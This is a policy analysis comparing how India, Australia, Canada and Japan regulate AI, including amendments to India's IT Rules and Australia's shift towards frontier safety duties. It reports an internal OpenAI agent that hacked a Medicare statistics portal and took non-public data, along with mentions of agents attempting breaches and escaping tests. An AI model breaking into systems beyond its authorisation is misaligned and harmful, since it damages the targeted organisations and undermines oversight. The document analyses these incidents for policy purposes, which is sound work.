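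Three days later Jitin Prasada, a junior minister, told the Rajya Sabha that a new horizontal AI law was "not required at this stage". Australia had dropped its own plan for mandatory AI rules earlier that month. In his statement, published in the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment* (2025), Prasada claimed that the guidelines did not allow companies to deploy high-risk systems without restriction. But he also said that they created no independent audits, appeals or oversight bodies, and left enforcement to sector regulators. The guidelines had no legal force, so any restriction had to come from the older laws.

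Those laws were weaker than the government implied. Most of the duties in the data protection act had not yet taken effect, because the government's November 2025 rules gave companies 18 months to comply. Prasada also named discrimination as a risk of AI, but India has no general law against discrimination by private employers, only narrower protections, such as laws protecting disabled people and requiring equal pay for men and women. In the British government's hypothetical hiring case, equality law at least applies to the firm that uses the biased tool, whereas in India a job applicant whom an AI system rejects because of caste or religion may have no claim against a private company.

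### Binding duties without an AI act

On 10 February 2026, eight weeks after Prasada's statement, the government amended the IT Rules of 2021 to add binding rules on one kind of AI output. The changes took effect ten days later.

The government can make rules of this kind quickly because the IT Act, which Parliament has already passed, authorises it to fill in the details. Ministers must lay new rules before Parliament, which can reject them, but the rules take effect without a vote. In 2024 Mohanty and Sahu reported that the ministry was considering amendments to the IT Act itself as a faster option than a new statute. Amending only the rules was faster still. The data protection act took five years from first official draft to become law.

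The amendments define "synthetically generated information" as audio or visual content that AI has created or altered so that it looks or sounds authentic. The definition excludes routine editing, changes that improve accessibility, and good-faith educational or design work, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). In practice, the duties depend on the situation:

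| Situation | What the amended rules require |
|---|---|
| A court or an authorised official orders a platform to remove a deepfake | Remove it within three hours (previously 36) |
| A woman complains that a platform is hosting a sexual deepfake of her | Act within two hours (previously 24) |
| An online service lets users generate realistic images | Label the images and, where technically feasible, embed a permanent marker of their origin |
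| A user uploads a realistic AI video to a large social network | Ask the user whether it is synthetic, check the answer and label the video |
| A chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in writing | Nothing specific, because the definition does not cover text |
| A developer releases a model that is unusually good at hacking | No duty to test the model or report incidents |

Suppose an AI-generated video shows a candidate taking a bribe, and at noon a court orders a social network to remove it. If the video is still up after three o'clock, the network can lose its safe harbour. The candidate could then sue the network for defamation as if it had published the video, and prosecutors could charge it under any criminal law that the video breaks. There is no fixed fine, so the penalty depends on the other laws that apply to the content.

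The short deadline helps victims, since a fake video can reach millions of people in an afternoon. It also encourages platforms to remove too much, because in three hours a company can seldom establish whether an official's order is lawful or whether a video is obvious satire. A company that refuses an order risks losing its legal protection, but it usually risks nothing by removing a lawful post. The deadline applies to any material that a court or authorised official orders a platform to remove, not only AI content, so an amendment that the government presented as a response to deepfakes also increased its power over ordinary speech.

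#### Where the method runs out

Rules can't go further than the act that authorises them. On 6 April 2023, a day after Vaishnaw's reply about AI, the government amended the IT Rules to let an official unit identify false statements about the government's own business. Platforms that left such posts up would have risked losing their safe harbour. The Bombay High Court struck down this provision in September 2024, holding that it was unconstitutional and went beyond the IT Act. An attempt to license frontier models by amending the same rules would probably face the same challenge.

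Threatening to withdraw safe harbour is also a poor way to control AI developers. Safe harbour protects companies that carry other people's content, but a chatbot writes its own answers. If its developer never had safe harbour for those answers, the ministry has no protection to withdraw. One lawyer told Mohanty and Sahu that the act's definitions were "being stretched too thin" when applied to AI. The lawyer thought that generative AI systems may fit neither of the act's main categories, intermediary and publisher.

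On 30 March 2026 the ministry published further draft amendments for public consultation, as Khaitan & Co's *Global AI Brief* (2026) records. Under the draft, platforms would have to comply with the ministry's advisories, codes of practice and guidelines as part of their due diligence, and could lose their safe harbour if they didn't. AZB & Partners' *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026), which still listed the amendments as a draft in July, notes that the ministry would have to issue such documents in writing and give their legal basis. The ministry also proposed that labels on AI-generated video stay visible for the whole video.

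If the draft became law, an advisory like the one of March 2024 could be binding from the day the ministry sent it. The ministry would have to state the advisory's legal basis, which is an improvement on 2024 because a company could challenge that basis in court. But officials would not have to lay each advisory before Parliament, so they could create new duties for AI services with even less scrutiny than a change to the rules receives.

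A dispute over messaging apps in the summer of 2026 shows how far the ministry already stretches its powers over platforms. On 29 June, WhatsApp announced optional usernames. The ministry worried that criminals would misuse them and gave the company three days to explain why the ministry should not act under section 79 and the IT Rules. It also asked WhatsApp to delay the feature in India until consultations were finished, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (2026). Like the advisory that the ministry had withdrawn two years earlier, this was a request to delay a product until the government was satisfied, although it did not concern AI.

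### The turn towards a law

Vaishnaw first signaled a new position in June 2026, when he told the news agency PTI that India's information technology law was written long before AI's rapid rise and that a new legal framework might be necessary.

Krishnan went further on 3 July at a cybersecurity event in Delhi. He said existing law had been adequate for "our initial concerns", which the government had met with new rules under older acts. He then said, "We may need to make a new law" (Kumar's *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns* (2026)). He recalled that he and Vaishnaw had always promised to look at AI regulation when the time was right, and said "it appears that the time is getting right". Asked for a timetable, Krishnan told reporters that officials could prepare draft legislation but he could not comment on when it would come out. Six days later he said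 the ministry would begin talks with interested groups and start drafting (IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (2026)).

Krishnan gave his clearest explanation in an interview later that month. He said people worldwide now believed that AI needed regulation, and that the United States, once "the loudest voice against AI regulation", was "regulating access to certain frontier models" (Prokerala's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026)). He still wanted rules that would not stifle innovation.

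He had dealt with those American restrictions himself. In June, at talks in Washington, he had asked for assurances that the United States would not suddenly cut India off from models such as Anthropic's Claude after India had built them into public services, according to *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026). In July his government was seeking access to Mythos, a restricted Anthropic model that can find software vulnerabilities, but US export limits were the main obstacle. Meanwhile, India's computer emergency response team was testing software with other models, which offered about 60–70% of Mythos's capabilities (*India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost*, 2026).

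On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month. The paper would cover safety, deepfakes, cybersecurity, psychological disorders and job skills, and form the basis for future rules. He said "AI and other technologies cannot be regulated by law alone", and that industry "has to take the primary responsibility" for the risks, as quoted in The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). He called the combination of law and technical tools, such as software that detects deepfakes, a "techno-legal" approach. The government had used the same term in December 2025 to explain why it did not need an AI law.

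On 23 October, Vaishnaw said at a conference in New Delhi that AI's risks now warranted a law and additional regulation. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) noted that he did not say what had changed his mind. He also did not describe the duties a law might contain. By then the consultation paper was due "in the coming weeks".

The government was also considering how to reduce its dependence on foreign models without a new law. Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) reported on 9 November that the government might ask critical sectors such as defence and aerospace to prefer Indian models and avoid foreign frontier systems.

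The consultation paper did not appear within the month that Vaishnaw had allowed. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry blamed the delay on developments in advanced models. The newspaper connected the delay with worldwide concern about AI and encryption. A day earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had said in a joint statement that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

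The ministry's explanation is plausible, since a paper that deals with cybersecurity would look out of date if it ignored such a discovery. But it is incomplete, because the paper was already four weeks late when the companies made their announcement. The government had also already missed a similar deadline. Its committee on AI and copyright finished one working paper in December 2025 and promised a second within two months, but had still not prepared it in October (Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026)). Models will keep improving, so if each advance justified another delay, the ministry would never publish. Uncertainty is a better reason to postpone a statute than a consultation, which is meant to find out what people think before the government decides.

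### Did the old reasons fail, or did events overtake them?

The government has not said that its original reasons were wrong. Vaishnaw argued in 2023 that AI would help the economy grow, and he and Krishnan still say that regulation must leave room for innovation. Neither has offered evidence on whether the absence of a law helped Indian AI companies.

According to Krishnan, the reasons for waiting were always temporary and the time for a law has now come. The record partly supports him. Prasada had qualified his statement with "at this stage", and Krishnan himself had left room for a law if one became absolutely necessary. But nobody outside the ministry can check whether "the time is right". The guidelines had provided a better test, under which officials were to look for gaps in existing law and fill them with targeted amendments. A published list of gaps that amendments could not fill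 would have been a good reason to move to a statute. Press reports of Krishnan's and Vaishnaw's speeches do not mention such a list.

Vaishnaw's emphasis on deepfakes makes the official account harder to follow. In July Krishnan had said that existing law had handled deepfakes adequately, but three months later Vaishnaw made them a major focus of the paper that was supposed to lead to a new law. He may believe that the February amendments are not working, or that better fakes will soon make them ineffective, since he said people were finding fakes harder to recognise. But if the amendments are adequate, deepfakes are among the weakest reasons for an AI act. A statute would add much more in areas where the IT Rules do little, such as testing frontier models, reporting serious incidents and preventing discrimination by private companies.

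Events probably mattered more than any review of the law. Between December 2025 and July 2026, models that were very good at hacking became a practical concern for the Indian government, and the United States showed that it could restrict access to them. Krishnan announced the change at a cybersecurity event and cited the American restrictions as evidence of a new consensus. The restrictions are weak evidence for the kind of law India might pass, because controlling which countries can use a model is different from making its developer prove that it is safe. But they did change the politics, since a minister could no longer say that the leading AI power placed no restrictions on its frontier models.

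India's case is also relevant to the British argument that a country could lose access to frontier models by passing an AI law. Krishnan was negotiating for access to Mythos in the same weeks that he announced the drafting of a law, so he evidently did not think that preparing one would ruin his chances. India's large market may make him more confident than British ministers are. But his confidence is untested, because India has not yet proposed a duty that an American developer could refuse to accept.

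## Australia and Canada: two governments that dropped draft AI rules

Australia and Canada came much closer to passing AI laws than India, whose government ruled one out before drafting it. Canada's AI bill lapsed in January 2025, and the next government chose not to revive it. Australia's government consulted on ten mandatory "guardrails" in 2024 and dropped them the following year. It now plans to bring an AI bill to Parliament in early 2027.

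### The guardrails of 2024

Ed Husic, then Australia's industry minister, published the guardrails in a proposals paper on 5 September 2024. They would have applied to organisations that developed or used high-risk AI. A system could count as high-risk because of its use, for example if it affected people's health or legal rights. Advanced general-purpose models would count however they were used, because nobody could foresee all their uses.

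If a bank used AI to decide loan applications, the developer would have had to test the system, keep records and show that it complied with the guardrails. The bank would have had to tell applicants that AI was involved, let them challenge a refusal, and have staff who could overrule the system. On the same day, Husic released a voluntary standard with almost the same measures so that companies could start early.

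The paper left open how to make the guardrails binding. Parliament could amend existing laws one at a time, pass a framework law with definitions that the other laws would share, or pass a single AI act. That November a Senate committee asked for "new whole-of-economy, dedicated legislation" on high-risk uses. It wanted the law to cover general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT, according to iTnews' *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds*.

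### Why the government dropped them

The Labor government won re-election in May 2025, but Husic lost his place in the cabinet. In August the Productivity Commission, an independent body that advises the government on economic policy, recommended pausing work on the guardrails and passing AI-specific rules only as "a last resort". It estimated that AI could add A$116 billion to the economy over ten years, according to Information Age's *AI laws should be a last resort*.

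That estimate covers the value of AI as a whole, but arguing against the guardrails required an estimate of what they would cost. A duty to test loan software might reduce the A$116 billion by a tiny amount, or not at all if it reassured hesitant customers. The commission gave sounder advice when it told the government to look for gaps in existing law before writing a new one.

The National AI Plan of 2 December 2025 contained no mandatory guardrails. The government hoped to attract investment and raise productivity, and it considered Australia's existing laws strong enough to build on. It took the same position in its reply to the Senate committee, tabled on 1 April 2026, about 16 months after the committee had finished. The Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026) states that "established laws remain the foundation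 for addressing and mitigating AI-related risks".

The Australian Government (2026) compared AI's economic potential with electricity's on the page introducing that reply. Electricity is an awkward precedent for relying on general law, because Australian states have specific rules for it, including licences for electricians and safety rules for appliances.

Two measures took the place of the guardrails, and neither placed a legal duty on developers. In October 2025 a government centre had replaced the voluntary standard with shorter guidance. The government also created an AI Safety Institute, with A$29.9 million to set it up. Ayres and Charlton wrote in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* that it would "evaluate emerging AI capabilities" and share information about risks.

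### A law about data centres and copyright

Seven months after the plan, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that the government would legislate after all. In his speech *AI in Australia's interests*, given at the University of Sydney on 15 July 2026, he promised Australian Standards for AI that would be "clear, consistent and mandatory". He aimed to bring the legislation to Parliament early in 2027. An Office of AI in his department would coordinate the design.

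The speech was mostly about data centres and copyright. Large data centres would have to pay for their grid connections, put at least as much energy into the grid as they took out, and limit their water use. AI companies could not train models on Australian books, music or journalism without the creators' control. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) notes that he also called AI an urgent priority for defence.

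Frontier safety played only a small part. *AI in Australia's interests*, the press release that Albanese, Ayres and Charlton issued with the speech, listed safety among the requirements that the standards would make easier to verify, and promised separate priorities for consumer safety. Ayres, Leigh and Charlton published those priorities soon afterwards, giving particular attention to young people.

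Albanese argued that Australia had leverage because AI companies need its land and energy, and that it had to set terms before they built. He also repeated part of the earlier case for restraint, saying that trying to legislate for every possible risk "only creates the risk of Australia missing out on investment altogether".

He did not say the reasons given in December had been wrong, and he called it "only natural" that the government had so far dealt with AI issue by issue. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, said more directly in Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* that good intentions and voluntary standards "aren't doing a lot". Capital Brief's *Bargaining chips* pointed to a political motive, since the speech came a week before Labor's national conference and headed off a fight with unions that opposed a hands-off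 approach.

The opposition also wanted more scrutiny. On 20 August the government backed the opposition's proposal for a joint parliamentary committee on AI. Hastie, Duniam and Violi (2026) welcomed this in *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*. Nobody in the government yet knew that an AI agent had broken into a government website two months earlier.

### The breach of the Medicare portal

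In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, OpenAI had an internal agent researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of its public models. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, the agent hacked into a statistics portal of Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in Parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed a Services Australia address meant for security tips from the public. Staff noticed the email a day and a half later. The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute found out nine days after it was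 sent.

OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or passwords. OpenAI's agents had breached at least four Australian government websites, including the portal, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). Albanese said the direct consequences were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

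The email came 83 days after the breach. As far as the documents show, OpenAI did not identify what its agent had done until 54 days after the breach. A law requiring developers to report within 72 hours of discovery would therefore have brought the email forward by about 26 days. To shorten the first 54 days, a law would have to make developers monitor their agents closely enough to notice a break-in. The government was mostly responsible for the nine-day delay after the email.

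### What existing law required of OpenAI

Australia already had laws on reporting breaches. Operators of critical infrastructure must report serious cyber incidents to the government, in the worst cases within 12 hours, and organisations covered by privacy law must report serious leaks of personal information they hold. But these duties fall on the breached organisation. Services Australia could not report a breach it had not noticed, and OpenAI, which knew its agent had entered the agency's system, had no clear duty to tell anyone.

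The argument that existing law is enough fails here, because the law put the duty to report on the party that lacked the information.

Criminal law was also hard to apply. Australian hacking offences generally require a person to intend to access a system and know they have no permission. An AI agent is not a legal person, so prosecutors would have to show that OpenAI itself had the necessary intention, for example because its managers had authorised or tolerated the conduct. OpenAI said the breach was unintentional. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), an Associated Press report, found it unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law. "We would prosecute humans who did such hacking," said Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, which has a sponsorship agreement with OpenAI.

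The government could still complain, publicise the breach and ask questions. Albanese protested to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In October Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, apologised to the new parliamentary committee and described stronger internal safeguards, which were voluntary commitments. White reports the apology and the safeguards in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

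### The rapid review

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) reviewed the incident with the country's cyber security agencies, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. On 10 November the government published 18 recommendations and accepted them all. It withheld the report itself at first, as Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) noted. Albanese suggested that the reason was national security. PM&C has since published the report.

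#### Reporting

PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* describes OpenAI's cooperation after its first contact as constructive. But it found that "the initial timeliness and method of disclosure were inadequate", and recommended that the government consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The duty would cover hacking by agents and misaligned behaviour, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions.

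Including misaligned behaviour could make the reporting duty very broad. Developers often see models disobey or mislead them in tests, and if every case counted, the government would receive far more reports than it could read. But a duty limited to harm to outsiders would not cover a model that repeatedly tried and failed to escape a test environment. A workable law would probably need a short deadline for serious incidents and periodic summaries for the rest.

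Tony Burke, the minister for home affairs and cyber security, said AI had cut the time needed to exploit a software flaw from about two and a half years to about 10 hours (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*). If he is right, a 72-hour deadline might be too long when an agent has found a flaw that attackers could also use.

#### Criminal law

The reviewers recommended considering criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance". They also suggested a new failure-to-prevent offence, which a company would commit if a model it had developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken "reasonable steps to prevent that harm" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

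Australia introduced a similar offence for foreign bribery in 2024. A company can be guilty when someone working for it pays a bribe, even if no manager knew, unless it shows that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. If such an offence covered the Medicare breach, prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI intended the agent to hack the portal. This would be in line with Burke's view that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The trial would focus on the company's precautions, such as whether it had restricted the agent's internet access or checked its activity.

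It is hard to decide what counts as reasonable. Companies have had decades to learn how to prevent bribery, but developers are still working out how to control agents. A jury would need a standard to judge them by, so the offence depends on the government writing good technical rules first. The law would also have to specify who is responsible when a developer releases a model that anyone can download and another company removes its safeguards.

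#### Regulatory gaps and cooperation

More broadly, PM&C officials argued that because the market rewards companies for developing more capable systems quickly, the law should give them just as much reason to make those systems safe, with "meaningful consequences for harmful conduct". This conclusion differs sharply from the position ministers had taken in April. Officials thought more incidents were likely and that even developers did not know the full extent of the risks.

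But the reviewers wanted policy to be based on cooperation, since developers know the most about their own models. They recommended exchanging staff with frontier companies and continuing to encourage them to do research and safety work in Australia, to "maximise leverage". A court can collect a fine much more easily from a company with staff and property in the country. However, a government that has worked hard to attract an employer may hesitate to penalise it.

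Critics also faulted the government's performance. Its procedures worked well for malicious attacks by people, but officials had not designed them to recognise a new kind of breach. Technical staff were unsure whether this breach was novel, so for days nobody considered what it meant for policy. Requiring developers to report incidents would achieve little if the government handled their reports in the same way.

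### What the government announced on 10 November

Many of the recommendations on new law were only to "consider" or "explore" options, so the government committed to very little by accepting them. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) pointed out that they created no reporting duty and set no start date. In an announcement on the same day, the ministers went much further and promised a new AI safety regulator and mandatory duties for frontier developers, as part of the planned AI Standards.

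Developers would have to secure their models throughout development and use, manage serious risks, publish their safety plans, and report incidents to the government quickly. They would also have to let the AI Safety Institute evaluate their models independently, and the regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that refused.

None of this was in force by early December. The government was designing the standards and still aimed to introduce a bill in 2027, but it had not said how large the penalties would be. The criminal offences were still only options for officials to examine. A developer whose agent broke into an Australian website in December would have had the same legal duties as OpenAI had in June.

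The new measures overlap only partly with the 2024 guardrails:

| | Proposed in September 2024 | Announced in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers and users of high-risk AI, and developers of advanced general-purpose models | Frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia |
| Accountability | Publish a process for governing AI and complying with the rules | Publish safety plans |
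| Risk management | Identify and reduce risks | Identify and manage serious risks |
| Security and data | Protect systems and check the quality and origin of data | Keep security controls at every stage of development and use |
| Testing | Test systems and monitor them after release | Allow independent evaluation |
| Human control | Let people oversee the system and intervene | No equivalent announced |
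| Informing the public | Tell people about AI decisions, conversations and content | No equivalent announced |
| Complaints | Let affected people challenge a result | No equivalent announced |
| Sharing information | Developers and users inform each other about risks and failures | Developers report incidents to the government |
| Records | Keep records for outside assessors | No equivalent announced |
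| Proof of compliance | Assessment by the developer, an outside body or a regulator | Independent checks by the AI Safety Institute |
| Enforcement | Undecided | A new regulator with financial penalties, and possibly new criminal offences |

The government has therefore reversed its policy on frontier developers without bringing back the guardrails. The loan applicant in the earlier example would gain no new right to an explanation or to challenge the decision, and the bank would still be bound only by existing law. This approach resembles the narrow law that Britain's Labour Party promised in 2024.

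The new measures also suit the Medicare breach better than the guardrails proposed in 2024 would have. The 2024 paper mainly covered systems that companies sold or used on customers, whereas OpenAI's agent was internal. Even if Parliament had enacted the guardrails in 2025, they might not have required OpenAI to tell the government anything. It would be unfair to blame the breach on the decision to drop them.

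If the new law applies only to companies that want to operate in Australia, it will still not cover a foreign laboratory with no Australian customers, even though that laboratory's agents could reach an Australian website just as easily.

#### Leverage, and the people to do the testing

Australia's plan includes the kind of duty that Jonathan Reynolds, the British business secretary, rejected in December for fear of losing access to frontier models. Australia has about 28 million people, fewer than half as many as Britain, so by his reasoning it faces a greater risk of losing access. Albanese answers that developers want to build there. OpenAI has a partner for a 612-megawatt data centre in Sydney, and Anthropic has a partner for a 2.16-gigawatt site in Queensland. As of late September, both projects still needed government approval.

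Australia has this leverage only until companies build, as Albanese acknowledged when he warned that it could not reopen negotiations afterwards. Developers can also serve Australian customers from data centres abroad. They can look to the Trump administration for support, since it has already objected to Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s and to its plans for user safety rules. It will not be clear whether Albanese or Reynolds is right until a developer faces an actual duty.

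The AI Safety Institute's capacity may be a more immediate constraint. The Australian government committed A$29.9 million to set up the institute, while its British counterpart has £80 million a year. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked ministers, "Where are those people in the plan?" If there are too few testers, mandatory evaluations could face long delays or become a formality.

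### Canada's bill

Canada's draft rules were more detailed than Australia's. François-Philippe Champagne, then the industry minister, introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten the country's privacy law. AIDA would have applied to "high-impact" systems, which the government was to define later in regulations.

Anyone responsible for such a system would have had to assess and reduce the risks of harm and biased output, monitor whether the precautions worked, and publish a plain description of the system. They would also have had to notify the minister if its use caused or was likely to cause material harm. The minister could have ordered an audit, or told a company to stop using a system that created a serious risk of imminent harm. A company that broke these rules could have been fined up to C$10 million or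 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever was higher. The maximum rose to C$25 million or 5% for the worst offences, such as releasing a system that the company knew was likely to cause serious harm and that then caused it. Individuals could have gone to prison for these offences.

Critics objected that the bill left its most important definition to the government, and that the minister responsible for promoting the AI industry would also police it. In late 2023 Champagne proposed amendments that listed the high-impact uses, including hiring and healthcare, and added duties for general-purpose systems. A House of Commons committee was still working through the bill on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and Parliament's session ended. The bill lapsed because it had not passed by then.

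The government still wanted AIDA when the bill lapsed, so the choice not to pass it came later. Mark Carney became prime minister in March and appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first AI minister in May. In June Solomon said that Canada would stop "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" and focus on the economic benefits of AI. He did not plan to bring AIDA back as a whole, though he still wanted to protect people's data and privacy. He also argued that it was hard for Canada to act alone because the United States and China did not want to accept constraints.

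Solomon's argument was about innovation and competition, and did not depend on existing law covering the harms in AIDA. Canada was left with soft law and public research. Its voluntary code for developers of advanced generative AI dated from September 2023, and the government had launched an AI safety institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years.

In February 2026, a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, tested the policy far more seriously than the hacked portal had. It emerged that OpenAI had banned the attacker's account over violent content months before the shooting but had not told the police. Solomon summoned the company to Ottawa, and the first response to the case was a new voluntary commitment by OpenAI to change how it decides when to alert the police.

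In October 2026, reports emerged that AI agents had tried to breach a Canadian government website. AIDA in its original form would have been little help. It defined harm as injury, damage or economic loss to individuals, so an attempt to get into a government system would probably not have counted. Like the Australian guardrails, it mainly covered products that treat people badly, and its drafters had not planned for an agent that leaves its developer's control.

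### Did the incident cause Australia's reversal?

Albanese could not have been responding to the breach when he announced the legislation on 15 July. The breach had already happened, but OpenAI did not send its email until eight weeks later. His reasons at the time were sovereignty, energy, water and copyright, and the unions had also given him a political reason.

The Medicare breach did more to change the law's content. In July the government planned detailed rules for data centres but little on frontier safety. By November it wanted a safety regulator, compulsory incident reports and independent testing. Ministers explicitly linked these measures to the breach, and the review they had commissioned because of it recommended considering the reporting duty. But the breach was not the only influence. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) described a string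 of hacking incidents involving OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, and Australian ministers might have acted on those alone. India's government also moved towards a law that summer without a similar breach of its own.

The political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that a crisis leads to a new policy when somebody already has a proposal ready and politicians have a reason to adopt it. American drug law changed this way in 1962. Senator Estes Kefauver had a bill that began as an attack on high drug prices, and opponents had weakened it badly. Then newspapers reported that the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects abroad, and that one official at the drug regulator had kept it off the American market. Within three months Congress had passed a much stronger law, which left out most of the price measures but made companies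 prove that a drug worked before selling it.

Australia fits this pattern well. Ministers had already promised a bill, created an office to write it and chosen a date, so they could add frontier safety to work already under way. They could also borrow from the 2024 proposals and foreign laws. In October 2026, Canada, by contrast, had an expired bill and a minister who had publicly argued against regulating too much.

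The contrast is suggestive, but it cannot isolate the effect of an incident. The Australian agent got in and took data, while the reports from Canada concerned attempts. Canada also depends far more on trade with the United States, whose government dislikes foreign rules on American technology companies. In early December the Canadian reports were only about two months old, and ministers usually need longer than that to write a bill. The website, the shooting or Australia's example could each lead Canada to legislate, and trade could be the reason if it does not.

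Another problem is that people remember the incidents that led to laws and forget the rest. Measuring how often incidents cause reversals would require counting all the serious AI incidents that governments learned about, including those that led only to an apology. Tumbler Ridge shows that the number of victims is a poor guide to what follows. Nobody was hurt in the Medicare case, but the government itself was the victim, and it learned that the company responsible had known for at least four weeks.

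## Japan: an AI statute without penalties

Unlike Australia and Canada, Japan passed its AI law, but without penalties. Parliament approved the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and it was fully in force by 1 September. In November 2026 Japan outlined an amendment that would allow the government to punish companies for the first time.

### What the Act requires

Most of the Act's duties fall on the state. Under the official English text, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (Japanese Law Translation, 2025), the prime minister chairs an AI headquarters that includes every cabinet minister. The headquarters drafts a basic plan for AI research and use for the cabinet to approve. The government must also write guidelines in line with international norms, train specialists, and give researchers and companies access to shared computing facilities and data.

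Under Article 7, anyone who develops AI products or uses AI in business "must cooperate" with national and local government measures. Article 16 requires the state to collect information about AI and analyse cases in which wrongful or inappropriate use has infringed people's rights. Officials can then give companies guidance and advice. The Act does not let them inspect offices, compel companies to hand over documents or order changes to products, and it sets no fine for refusing to cooperate. The law firm One Asia Lawyers, in *日本のAI法制* (2026), considers Article 7 the only one of the Act's 28 articles that is, in substance, addressed to companies.

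The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* describes Japan as the second major economy in the Asia-Pacific region to enact comprehensive AI legislation. Even so, Japan deliberately abstained from regulating AI, because breaking Article 7 of the Act has no consequence and the government openly chose this design. But it abstained less completely than Britain or India, because the Act requires the state to maintain a plan and guidelines and to review whether the law is working.

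### Distrust, low use and law-abiding companies

In early 2024 the government seemed to prefer strong regulation, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. That February five lawyers and scholars in a working group of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party, including Tonomura, Okada and Ikugai, drafted a paper on whether frontier models needed legal regulation. The paper, *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* (2024), noted that Europe, the United States and China were all moving toward such regulation.

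A year later the government had settled on something much softer. Its reasons are in *中間とりまとめ* (2025), an interim report by its AI Strategy Council and a study group on AI rules. The council was worried that people in Japan neither trusted AI nor used it much:

| | Japan | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| People who think current rules make AI safe to use | 13% | Higher in all 16 other countries surveyed |
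| People who think AI needs regulation | 77% | Japan ranked near the middle |
| People who use generative AI | 9.1% | 46.3% in the United States, 56.3% in China |
| Companies that use generative AI at work | 46.8% | 84.7% in the United States, 84.4% in China |

The council reasoned that more people would use AI if they could tell which systems were safe, so reducing the risks would also help the industry. These surveys support having a law more than they support leaving out the penalties. In another survey of 4,000 people, the most common request of the government, at 66%, was for stronger legal measures against misuse and crime. Low use may also partly cause the distrust, since people tend to be wary of a technology they have never tried.

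It is too early to tell whether the Act has raised AI use. The news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (日本時事新聞) reported in *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示* (2026) that, according to figures presented to a government panel in October 2026, the share using generative AI was only 8.9% in health and social care and 12.4% in transport and logistics.

The council objected to penalties mainly because it thought Japanese companies took compliance so seriously that a new regulation could make them hesitate over research and products that the law allowed. It therefore wanted to regulate only where voluntary efforts could not be expected to work. This is an unusual innovation argument because the concern is that companies will overcomply. Clear definitions and exemptions would also reduce that risk, and the council itself asked for a clear line between what is allowed and what is not.

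The council also relied on existing law. Prosecutors had already used the criminal code against people who put celebrities' faces into sexual videos, wrote a computer virus with generative AI, or invented a female character to defraud people. In a table, the council matched each risk of AI with the laws that might apply. It listed only the basic law on suicide prevention, which mainly guides public policy, for a user who kills himself after becoming absorbed in conversations with a chatbot. The claims that helped Megan Garcia in Florida would be harder to bring in Japan, where product liability law covers physical goods but not software by itself. The council entered "none" under existing law for the possibility that humans lose control of a highly general AI.

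### How companies are supposed to comply

The details are in non-binding guidelines. The internal affairs and industry ministries published the AI Guidelines for Business in April 2024 and last updated them in March 2026. The guidelines set out ten principles, including safety, fairness, privacy and transparency, and assign responsibilities to developers, providers and users of AI. In December 2025 the AI headquarters adopted separate guidelines under the Act.

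If a Japanese company builds a hiring tool on another firm's model, then under the guidelines the model's developer should tell the company about the model's known limits, the company should pass on what matters to the employers who buy the tool, and the employers should watch for unfair results. If the developer says nothing, no official can fine it for ignoring the guidelines. But a buyer might write the guidelines into a contract, and a court hearing a negligence claim could use them as evidence of what a careful company does.

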